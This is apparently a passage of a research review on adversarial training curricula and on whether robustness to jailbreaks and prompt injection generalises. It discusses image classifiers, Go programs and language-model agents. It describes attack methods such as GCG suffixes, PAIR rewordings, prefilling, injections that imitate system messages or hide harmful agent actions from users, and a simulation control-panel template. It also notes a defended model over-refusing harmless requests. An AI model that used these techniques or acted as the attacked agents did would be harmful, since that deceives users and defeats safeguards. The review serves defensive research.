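Self-play makes attacks stronger as a by-product, because the attacker must keep beating an improving defender. A developer can also plan the increase by choosing a measure of attack strength and a rule for raising it. Most of the evidence on these planned curricula comes from image classifiers, where the number of steps in a gradient attack is an obvious but not very good measure of strength.

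### Arguments for and against starting weak

Very strong attacks can prevent a model from learning anything useful. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the way strong attacks keep altering an image after it has fooled the classifier. Inside the network, attacked pictures of cats end up among ordinary pictures of dogs, and the classifier has to fit both. On CIFAR10, ordinary adversarial training failed once the attack could change pixels by more than about 0.06 of their range, roughly twice the usual limit of 8/255.

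A model can also overfit to the attack it is trained against. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained a network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, against a ten-step attack from the start. At one point the network was 88% accurate against that attack, but 9% accurate against the same attack with 50 steps and 5% with 100 steps.

Another reason to start with weaker attacks applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn nothing from a group of attempts with identical outcomes. If an attack works on 95% of attempts, a group of eight will all have the same outcome about 66% of the time. If it works on 50%, this happens less than 1% of the time. It is therefore better to start with an attack that the model sometimes resists than with one that nearly always succeeds.

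However, weak attacks use up training time on inputs that may pose little threat, and the model can learn shortcuts from them. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on single-step attacks, the weakest gradient attacks, led to gradient masking. A curriculum that starts with single-step attacks risks the same result.

The case for a curriculum may also be weaker for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) suggests that very hard attacks early in training interfere with learning useful features, but a pretrained language model has already learned most of its features before adversarial fine-tuning begins.

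### Curriculum Adversarial Training

Cai and colleagues measure strength by the number of steps $k$ in projected gradient descent, where each step moves a pixel by $1/k$ of the allowed change. Their algorithm, Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), starts with unaltered images ($k=0$) and repeats the following steps:

1. Train the network for one pass over the data on attacks with $k$ steps.
2. Test it on separate validation images, counting an image as correct only if the network resists the attacks of every strength from 0 to $k$.
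3. If this score hasn't improved for ten passes, restore the best version of the network and raise $k$ by one.
4. Stop after the lesson with the largest $k$, which is 7 for CIFAR10 and 10 for SVHN.

The rule in step 3 looks for a plateau, so a network that stalls at low accuracy also moves on to stronger attacks.

With this basic version, the model lost robustness to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, accuracy against the six-step attack was close to 100% after the seven-step stage and below 10% by the nine-step stage. Cai and colleagues therefore added batch mixing, a form of replay in which each batch contains equal numbers of attacks at every strength up to the current one.

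The forgetting also casts doubt on the number of steps as a measure of an attack's strength. If more steps meant a stronger attack, a network that had learned to resist nine steps should still resist six. The network had probably learned something specific to each step count. This may have been the size of the changes, since a six-step attack changes pixels in units of a sixth of the limit and a nine-step attack in units of a ninth.

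The last component is quantisation, which rounds every pixel of an image to one of 16 levels before the finished network receives it. These levels are 17/255 apart, and on CIFAR10 an attack can move a pixel by at most 8/255 in either direction, so a rounded pixel can take no more than two values. Weak and strong attacks then often produce the same rounded image.

The table gives the share of test images on which no attack succeeded. The attacks included gradient attacks with 1 to 100 steps, a slower optimisation attack and attacks transferred from other networks.

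| Training | CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest attack throughout | 45.4% | 46.2% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| The same, with rounding | 46.3% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 61.9% |
| Curriculum | 41.1% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with rounding | 62.8% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| All strengths mixed, no curriculum | 38.7% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
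| The same, with rounding | 39.9% | 35.3% | 72.7% | 41.9% |
| Curriculum and mixing | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, with rounding (full CAT) | 65.9% | 69.3% | 75.7% | 74.6% |

Full CAT beat training on the strongest attack by 21 to 56 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by five or six points on CIFAR10 and about one point on SVHN.

The curriculum helped only when combined with rounding. Without rounding, it did worse than training on the strongest attack in all four columns, and adding batch mixing took accuracy below 3%. The networks trained this way resisted attacks up to their training strength on 65% to 79% of images, so they had fitted the training attacks and failed against stronger ones, which is the problem the curriculum was meant to solve.

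Rounding (quantisation) is another reason to be cautious about the high figures. It can cause gradient masking, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken quantisation when it was the only defence. On CIFAR10, however, rounding raised the accuracy of networks trained on the strongest attack by less than one point, so it can't have made the attacks ineffective in every case.

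CAT's lead was much smaller when Wang and colleagues retested it a year later on a WideResNet, a larger network. CAT kept 46.1% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for training on a strong attack throughout. It did 4.5 points worse than that baseline against C&W, an attack that optimises a different loss. Wang and colleagues mention only the rising number of steps when they describe their version of CAT. If they left out the rounding, their result is weak evidence about full CAT, but like the rows above, it shows no clear benefit from the curriculum alone.

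### Measuring convergence instead of counting steps

Wang and colleagues argue that the number of steps is an unreliable measure because extra steps can overshoot. In one of their experiments, each step covered a sixth of the allowed change, so 12 steps could cross the whole box of allowed changes. Training with more steps, up to 40, barely improved the network's robustness.

They measure instead how close the attack has come to a maximum of the loss. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the attacked one, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x'$. Their measure is

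$$c(x') = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\; g\rangle$$

The first term is the most that any allowed change could raise the loss if the loss were linear. The second is how much the current change would raise it under the same assumption. The difference is never negative, and when it is zero, small moves no longer raise the loss.

If an image had two pixels, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $g = (3,-1)$, the best possible gain would be $8\times(3+1)=32$. An attack that changed the pixels by $(8,0)$ would gain 24, so $c=32-24=8$. If it changed them by $(8,-8)$ and the gradient stayed the same, it would gain 32, so $c=0$.

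The schedule stops attacking each image once $c$ falls below a threshold that shrinks as training goes on:

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max}\left(1-\frac{t}{T'}\right),\,0\right)$$

For CIFAR10, $c_{\max}$ is 0.5, $t$ counts passes over the data, and $T'$ is 100 of the 120 passes. The threshold is 0.25 halfway to $T'$ and zero for the last 20 passes, so those attacks run at full strength.

This design followed from a simpler experiment, in which Wang and colleagues replaced a ten-step attack with a single-step one for the first 20 of 120 passes and kept everything else the same. The final network was more robust than one trained on the ten-step attack throughout. The benefit of starting with the weaker attack shrank when they reduced the allowed change to 2/255, which fits the idea that a curriculum is useful when full-strength attacks would overwhelm the network.

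Their theory supports using strong attacks late in training more than it supports using weak ones early. They prove that, if the loss is smooth and curves downwards around each image, training converges to within an error proportional to the largest remaining $c$. This is a reason to finish with well-converged attacks, but it is equally consistent with using them from the beginning.

### Friendly Adversarial Training

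In Zhang and colleagues' Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), the strength of an attack depends on how soon it fools the classifier. FAT attacks an image until the classifier gets it wrong, continues for $\tau$ more steps and then stops. With $\tau=0$, the attacked image lies just over the decision boundary, the line between one class and another. With $\tau$ equal to the maximum number of steps, FAT becomes ordinary adversarial training. If an attack never fools the classifier, FAT uses the full-strength version.

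The formal objective reverses the usual inner problem. Among all allowed changes that make the classifier prefer a wrong label by a margin of at least $\rho$, it picks the one with the smallest loss:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} L(\theta,x',y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta,x',y) - \min_{y'} L(\theta,x',y') \ge \rho$$

Early in training, one or two steps are enough to fool the network. As the network becomes more robust, the attacks need more steps, so they get stronger without a preset schedule. Stopping the attacks early also saves computation. Raising $\tau$ above about 2 lowered accuracy on unaltered images without making the network noticeably more robust.

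The next table puts the methods side by side on CIFAR10, using WideResNets. All the test attacks could change pixels by up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | 20-step attack | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong attack throughout | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| CAT | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Convergence-based schedule | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
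| FAT, training limit 8/255 | 89.3% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| FAT, training limit 16/255 | 87.0% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The largest gains are against the single-step attack, which is the least important of the three. The best curriculum gained less than two points against C&W. At the same training limit as the baseline, FAT improved accuracy on unaltered images by two points but barely changed accuracy against the two stronger attacks. Its gains against those attacks came from doubling the limit, and the table has no result for ordinary training at the doubled limit.

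The same happened when Zhang and colleagues added early stopping to TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. At the usual limit, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, and accuracy against the 20-step attack fell from 56.6% to 56.0%.

Bai and colleagues conclude that curricula mainly improve accuracy on unaltered images while preserving robustness. That describes FAT well, but CAT lost ten points on unaltered images and the convergence-based schedule lost two. On a small eight-layer network, though, both gained about six points. Accuracy against transferred attacks rose by the same amount, from about 66% to 72%, so the apparent gain in robustness to those attacks mostly reflects better classification of unaltered images.

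AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that researchers later adopted to catch overstated defences, gives only a partial check. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists AutoAttack accuracies for many methods. These include 44.0% for training on a strong attack throughout and 50.7% for ATES, a curriculum similar to FAT, but also 53.1% for TRADES and 54.0% for another method without a curriculum. The paper has no score for CAT or the convergence-based schedule. Its figure for FAT, 53.5%, is higher than FAT's accuracy against the weaker 20-step attack, so the two numbers probably come from different models. The networks also differ, but these scores don't suggest that a curriculum is necessary for good results.

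### What makes a text attack stronger?

Researchers can strengthen an image attack gradually without changing the type of attack. For text attacks, each available measure of strength captures only part of what makes an attack hard to resist.

| Measure | What the curriculum raises | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query budget | The number of tries the attacker gets | More tries may only repeat one technique |
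| Suffix length | The number of tokens added after a harmful request | It can't rank attacks that reword the request |
| Number of turns | The length of the conversation | Some turns may add nothing to the attack |
| Success rate | How often the attack beats the current model | Judge errors and unlearnable attacks rank as strongest |
| Technique | The kind of manipulation | Techniques have no natural order |

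Ranking attacks by how much computation they need can go badly wrong. R2D2 resisted GCG but not past-tense rewrites. A GCG attack takes minutes of computation, while a past-tense rewrite takes one call to a language model, so a curriculum ordered by computation would have put the rewrites first.

Success rate is the only one of these measures that can compare attacks of every kind, and developers can also use it to identify which attacks will give reinforcement learning a useful signal. But it depends on the model, so developers have to keep measuring it during training. The ranking may also change completely, since an attack that is easy for one version of the model can be hard for the next.

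### Short suffixes against long ones

Of the measures of attack strength, suffix length has the most careful evidence from language models. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG attacks. Each run used a single suffix length between 5 and 50 tokens, and they tested the models on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

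Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rates of suffix attacks by at least 30%, even when the attacks were 120 tokens long. For GCG, success rates on all five models rose with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in testing and training. The correlations were all above 0.7. By this rule, doubling the training length covers attacks four times as long. Training on 10 tokens and testing on 30 gives a ratio of 0.55, and so does training on 20 and testing on 120.

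Fu and colleagues derived the ratio from a much simpler problem, in which a one-layer linear transformer predicts a number from $N$ worked examples in its input and the attacker adds $M$ altered examples. The part of their error bound that depends on the attack is proportional to $N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$, which is $N^2$ times the fourth power of the ratio. The theorem is about regression error, so only the experiments can support the claim about refusals.

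The rule is less reliable for suffix attacks that the models hadn't trained on. For BEAST, a search program, the correlation was 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 on Llama-3-8B. The length of the training suffixes made little difference against PAIR, which adds no suffix. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71% to 20% after training on 5-token suffixes and to 26% after training on 50-token ones. With 100 test requests, the difference between 20% and 26% could easily be due to chance.

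Each run kept its suffix length fixed, so these results don't test a short-to-long curriculum. But if training on 20-token suffixes already defends against 120-token attacks, later training on long suffixes can add little.

A curriculum would also save only a modest amount of computation. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 and 20.4 hours with 50. A curriculum that split its updates equally among the six lengths would take about 15 hours, so it would be worthwhile only if it worked better than training at a fixed length of 20 or 30 tokens.

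### Other curricula for language models

Multi-turn attacks seem well suited to a curriculum, because a developer could start with short conversations and lengthen them. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) sorts existing multi-turn defences into supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn data, preference training on pairs of replies, and newer approaches such as training attacker and defender together. It describes none that lengthen the conversations during training. Its main criticism is that these defences don't identify which earlier turns created the danger. Ordering attacks by number of turns would have the same flaw, since a six-turn attack with four turns of small talk may be no harder to resist than a two-turn one.

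*PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (Du, 2025) ranks attacks on language models by complexity, introduces the harder ones gradually, and credits this curriculum with a 23% improvement over standard adversarial training. The evidence is weak. The ablation table removes three other components but never the curriculum, and the result is hard to check because the paper uses labels such as "Model A" instead of the models' names.

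Curricula have also been designed for attackers. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trains an attacker against three weakened copies of its target, from the weakest to the strongest. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), the first target is a copy of the original model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and later targets regain the original's refusals step by step. Both curricula help an attacker find its first successes, when rewards would otherwise be rare. A developer could train a defender on the resulting attacks in any order.

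In self-play and similar loops, such as the one in IH-Challenge, attacks get harder over training without anyone planning the order. These loops also change which attacks the defender sees, so their good results are not evidence that weak-to-strong ordering helps.

### Testing the order itself

To attribute an improvement to the order, a developer has to train two models on the same attacks, one from weak to strong and the other in random order. Everything else should match, including the number of updates and the share of attacks at each strength.

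The closest comparison on images is between Cai and colleagues' results for batch mixing with and without the curriculum. With pixel rounding, the curriculum raised accuracy by 26 and 34 points on CIFAR10 and by 3 and 33 points on SVHN. Without rounding, it lowered accuracy by 29 to 36 points in every case. Because the curriculum helped only with rounding, the benefit is hard to attribute to order in general.

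These two versions also trained on different amounts of each attack. Suppose the eight CIFAR10 lessons, from zero to seven steps, are equally long. Unaltered images belong to every lesson's mixture, so their average share under the curriculum is

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac18\right) \approx 34\%$$

The seven-step attack appears only in the last lesson, where it makes up an eighth of each batch, or 1.6% of the training overall. Without the curriculum, each strength gets 12.5%. The curriculum therefore changes how much of each strength the model sees as well as the order. To test the order alone, a shuffled control would need to keep the curriculum's proportions, including 34% for the weakest strength and 1.6% for the strongest.

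Wang and colleagues' experiment has a similar gap, because the network that trained on single-step attacks for the first 20 passes also saw fewer strong attacks in total. A control could scatter those 20 passes through the training or put them at the end. For FAT, a developer could record how many steps the attacks took in each pass, then do a second run that uses the same numbers in random order.

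In the bandit experiments on 21 image attacks, choosing attacks at random beat a fixed order, though the difference was clear only on SVHN. This shows that a predictable order can do harm, but it is only indirect evidence about ordering attacks from weak to strong, because the experiments rotated different attacks rather than gradually increasing their strength.

Suffix length would be a good first way to test the effect of order in language models. A developer could fine-tune three copies of a model on GCG attacks with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, using the same number of attacks at each length. One copy would see the attacks from shortest to longest, another from longest to shortest, and the third in random order. If the attacks came from a stored set, all three copies would train on the same texts, but some attacks might stop working before a copy reached them. Generating new attacks against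 each copy during training would keep them effective, but the attacks would then match across copies only in length.

The ascending copy would finish on the longest suffixes, and might resist them better because it trained on them last. All three runs should therefore end with the same short mixed phase. The developer should also test attacks without suffixes, such as PAIR, and check for over-refusal. Distinguishing a 50% attack success rate from a 40% one would take nearly 400 test requests per model, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Repeating the training several times for each order would show how much of any difference came from chance in training.

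## Does the robustness hold against attacks never trained on?

The order of the training attacks matters little if the model resists only those attacks. How general its robustness looks depends on which of the five tests researchers apply. Adversarially fine-tuned models generally resist new samples from the attacker they trained against, and often resist other attackers that use similar methods. Results for new techniques and new task domains are mixed. Adaptive attackers with enough time have beaten nearly every defence they targeted.

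### New samples and new attackers

The most systematic study of the easier tests is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation FAR AI. Its experiments mostly used classifiers, made by fine-tuning language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as separating spam from ordinary email. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the results don't depend on a judge model. In each round of adversarial training, a program attacked the current model and added 200 attacked texts to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data.

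The training attack was GCG, which here added ten tokens to the end of a text. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial fine-tuning cut its success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. The models resisted new samples of this attack and also a stronger version of GCG. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they used more computation.

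Howe and colleagues tested models trained against GCG on a new attack, BEAST, which builds its suffix one token at a time. The models resisted BEAST about as well as expected from their resistance to GCG. The robustness held, but the test was mild because BEAST is weaker than GCG and, like GCG, adds its tokens at the end.

Robustness carried over less well from a weak attack to a strong one. Training small models on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), found that larger models gained more. On the spam task, random-token training cut GCG's success rate to below 25% for models with more than 100 million parameters, while it stayed near 70% for smaller ones. Howe, Zajac and colleagues suggested that transfer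 between attacks might emerge with scale. The two versions used the same family of models but differed in their training details, which is a reason to distrust claims about transfer based on a single training recipe.

### New techniques

FAR AI also tested attacks placed elsewhere in the text. After training on suffixes, large models kept most of their robustness when GCG put its tokens 90% of the way through the text, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. The researchers ran this last test with only one training run per model because it needs much more computation. Moving ten meaningless tokens from the end of an email to the start doesn't change whether it is spam, so the models had probably learned something tied to the attack's position.

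Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, examined a larger change of technique. They asked whether a model could learn to resist text attacks without training on any. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Their attack keeps the words of a harmful request $x$ and adds a small change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token, searching for the changes that make a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely:

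$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

Here $E(x)$ stands for the request's embeddings and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change. The model then trains to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal $y$ more likely, and the third preserves the model's answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so ten gradient steps are enough for each attack. R2D2, which searches for text with GCG, needed 299 times as much computation over the whole training run.

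Text attacks also reach the model as embeddings, so a model that resists every small change to a request's embeddings could plausibly resist some of them too. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small models on 40 harmful requests with GCG, PAIR and a genetic search for jailbreaks. They reported large improvements in robustness, in some cases to complete resistance, and concluded that robustness to embedding attacks can extend to text attacks. They also found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests, such as one for a story, when it received them in the same chat format as the safety tests.

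In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models against an adversary that changes the hidden activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In the targeted version, the adversary chooses the changes that make a specific harmful answer most likely, and the model trains to refuse despite them. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network. They expected activations to represent ideas more abstractly than words do, so that one change could stand for many different texts.

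Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training on Llama3-8B with a version that added attacks on embeddings and activations. The PAIR attack succeeded 8.9% of the time before any of this training, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% with the attacks added. For prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, the rates were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. They could still find jailbreaks by hand. They also warn that in some cases most of the successes counted by the judge model may have been false, so the true rates may be lower.

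*MIXAT* provides a later audit of both methods. The next table gives its attack success rates for Llama3-8B on 40 harmful requests.

| Training | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | TAP | PAIR | Any attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 47.5% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Embedding attacks | 7.5% | 5% | 47.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Latent attacks, published model | 0% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
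| Latent attacks, trained again for the audit | 17.5% | 52.5% | 20% | 37.5% | 67.5% |

Training on embedding attacks protected models against GCG and human-written jailbreaks, neither of which it included, but failed completely against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request. This is probably because GCG and most jailbreak templates keep the words of the harmful request, so its embeddings stay close to those the model trained on, while PAIR and TAP replace those words. Hu and colleagues' diffusion-model prompts also succeeded against a model trained this way, which fits this explanation.

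Robustness from training on latent attacks carried over to rewordings better, but the results varied widely between training runs. *MIXAT* tested two versions of Zephyr-7B and found that at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests against the first and 52.5% against the second. However, the second model scored 22.9% on a general knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%, so it resisted attacks partly because training had ruined its general abilities. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the limits of latent training to the narrow range of harmful behaviours that its attacks target. It proposes attacks without a specific target answer, which are meant to cover more behaviours rather than more ways to request the same ones.

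### New task domains

There is less evidence on new domains because developers seldom publish which domains they trained on. The two clearest results come from developers' own tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of GPT-Red's attacks in a held-out programming domain, and Gemini 2.5 remained highly vulnerable to TAP on a calendar tool absent from its training.

Outsiders can at least compare one model across several domains. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called tools through text and 16.2% when it operated a computer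 through screenshots. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 0.6% and 1.1%. The most effective strategies also differed between tool use, computer use and programming, and only one ranked in the top three in more than one setting. A model that has learned to resist the common attacks in one setting may therefore have little practice with those that work best in another.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports much higher failure rates on tasks with legal documents, where an injection might, for example, redirect a lawyer's confidential email. GPT-5.4 failed in 58% to 59% of cases, depending on the software that ran the agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 9.5% to 12.5%. An open 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI failed in only 30.9% because it could not handle long inputs and missed the planted text. Tests in an unfamiliar domain therefore need to check that the model read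 the attack.

### Adaptive attackers against fine-tuned models

Nasr and colleagues give the strongest evidence that robustness seldom survives an adaptive attacker. Their attacks all repeat a loop of proposing attack texts, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating how the next ones are proposed. They ran this loop in four forms. The first follows gradients, the second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and the third is a genetic search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts. The fourth was an online contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the form they expected to work best and checked the successful attacks by hand.

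Three of the 12 defences they broke fine-tune the model itself. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat it on 100% of requests from the HarmBench benchmark. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in the part of the input reserved for them, and the same kind of attacker made the model print a forbidden phrase in every case tested. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, while the genetic search succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system that runs the model.

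These defences were trained on attacks or examples prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues think that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when a program optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack it optimises. Their results therefore don't settle how well loops such as GPT-Red's would do. PIPETTE's low rates under adaptive search are more encouraging, but a small model wrote the attacks.

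On a selected subset of scenarios, the human contestants broke 100% and the genetic search broke 69%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, so these results show that a crowd can find attacks the search misses, but not that a typical person would outperform it.

### Go programs that trained against their attackers

Go offers a test of training with the attacker in the loop. Programs play Go far better than any person, each move comes from a short list of legal moves, and a program can't become robust by refusing to play. Researchers nevertheless found a "cyclic" attack that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, a threat that human amateurs easily learn to spot.

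In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the current attacker, and then a new attacker learned to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The training data kept games from every earlier round, so the method included replay. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, KataGo usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and, as expected with replay, all earlier ones.

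The researchers then trained a new attacker that was not part of the nine rounds. They started from an early version of an older attacker, from before it used the cyclic strategy. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play better than any human. It won less often when the program searched more positions. The last attacker from the nine rounds, trained with 26% of the program's computation, still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

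The new attacker had found another cyclic attack. Its rings had a different shape and different stones around them, but a person would defend against them in the same way. Although the program had passed the test of new samples, it failed against a new attacker using the same technique it had practised against for nine rounds. All nine earlier attackers had also used cyclic attacks, so changing the attacker each round had added little variety. Tseng and colleagues identify two gaps, a lack of diversity in the training examples and poor generalisation from them.

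A separate defence had the more familiar problem of failing against new attacks. KataGo's developer had added hand-made cyclic positions to its normal training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. With further training, an attacker got its win rate back up to 92% using a variant of the same strategy. Another attacker won 91% of games with a new strategy, tricking KataGo into giving away two stones under a rule about repeated positions. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind language models, did not remove the cyclic weakness either.

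A Go program may be harder to defend than a language model in one respect. The attackers played vast numbers of games against a fixed copy, while a company can limit how often outsiders query its model. But anyone can download an open model and attack it as often as they like.

### Outside tests of commercial models in 2026

Outsiders can't tell which attacks a commercial model never trained on. But the attackers in the 2026 tests are people and programs that the model's developer doesn't control, and they can adapt. AI companies sponsored the Gray Swan competition and some of their staff co-authored the paper, so it is not fully independent, but the contestants wrote the attacks and did not know which model they were attacking.

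Contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them. General ability explained little of the difference. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a science test score and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

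The attack success rates depend on the competition's rules. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause, which made the attacks easier than most real ones. Having to hide the attack from the user made it harder. Opus took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but only about a quarter of those also passed the checks on its final reply and counted toward the headline rate. Most of the models ran without their reasoning mode.

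Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore see a low success rate and learn little from it. Some attacks were also very general. One template, in which the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes to the text.

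In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li replaced human attackers with three leading language models. Each attacker got 15 rounds at each of 21 scenarios and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this increase, since an attacker with a constant 1% chance per round would reach $1-0.99^{15}$, or 14%. Comparing these results with 15 attempts that ignore the defender's replies would show how much the attackers gained by adapting.

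Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, which supports testing with several attackers. Average rates are a poor guide to particular weaknesses. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded in 60% of runs against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. In DTap's legal tasks, GPT-5.4 did far worse than Opus. The two benchmarks use different attackers, scoring and tasks, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

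Some developers now publish results from Gray Swan's trained attacker, Shade. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan took 85 realistic recordings of agents at work, planted an attack by Shade where an outsider could have put it, and let the model being tested continue from there. Shade had trained against Claude models. Another company's model may therefore have a low attack success rate because the attacks were fitted to Claude, and the report urges caution in comparing models. Training Shade against the model being tested would be a stricter test.

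### From one attempt to a hundred

Success rates per attempt can look reassuringly small. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
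| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the attack success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. An attacker who can send a thousand emails almost for free would hardly notice the difference.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over ten tasks, where attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task and never on the other nine. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly broken the first task and none of the others, so the share of broken tasks is 10% instead of 63%. However, an attacker who doesn't care which task they break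 can find the weak one and will almost surely succeed.

The competition shows this unevenness. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or 324 per scenario. With the same 0.5% chance of success on every attempt, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some of the difference may come from contestants spreading their effort unevenly, but the successes clearly clustered in certain scenarios.

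Attempts can also fail together when mode collapse makes them all repeat one trick that the model recognises.

The formula understates the danger when an attacker learns which attacks work. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and reran them on the same models, and at least half worked again. An attacker may need 200 attempts to get the first success against Opus, but only about two for each later one. A success rate averaged over all attempts hides this difference. For a product with many users, how often a known attack works again may matter more than how often attackers find new ones.

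### What a defence costs the attacker

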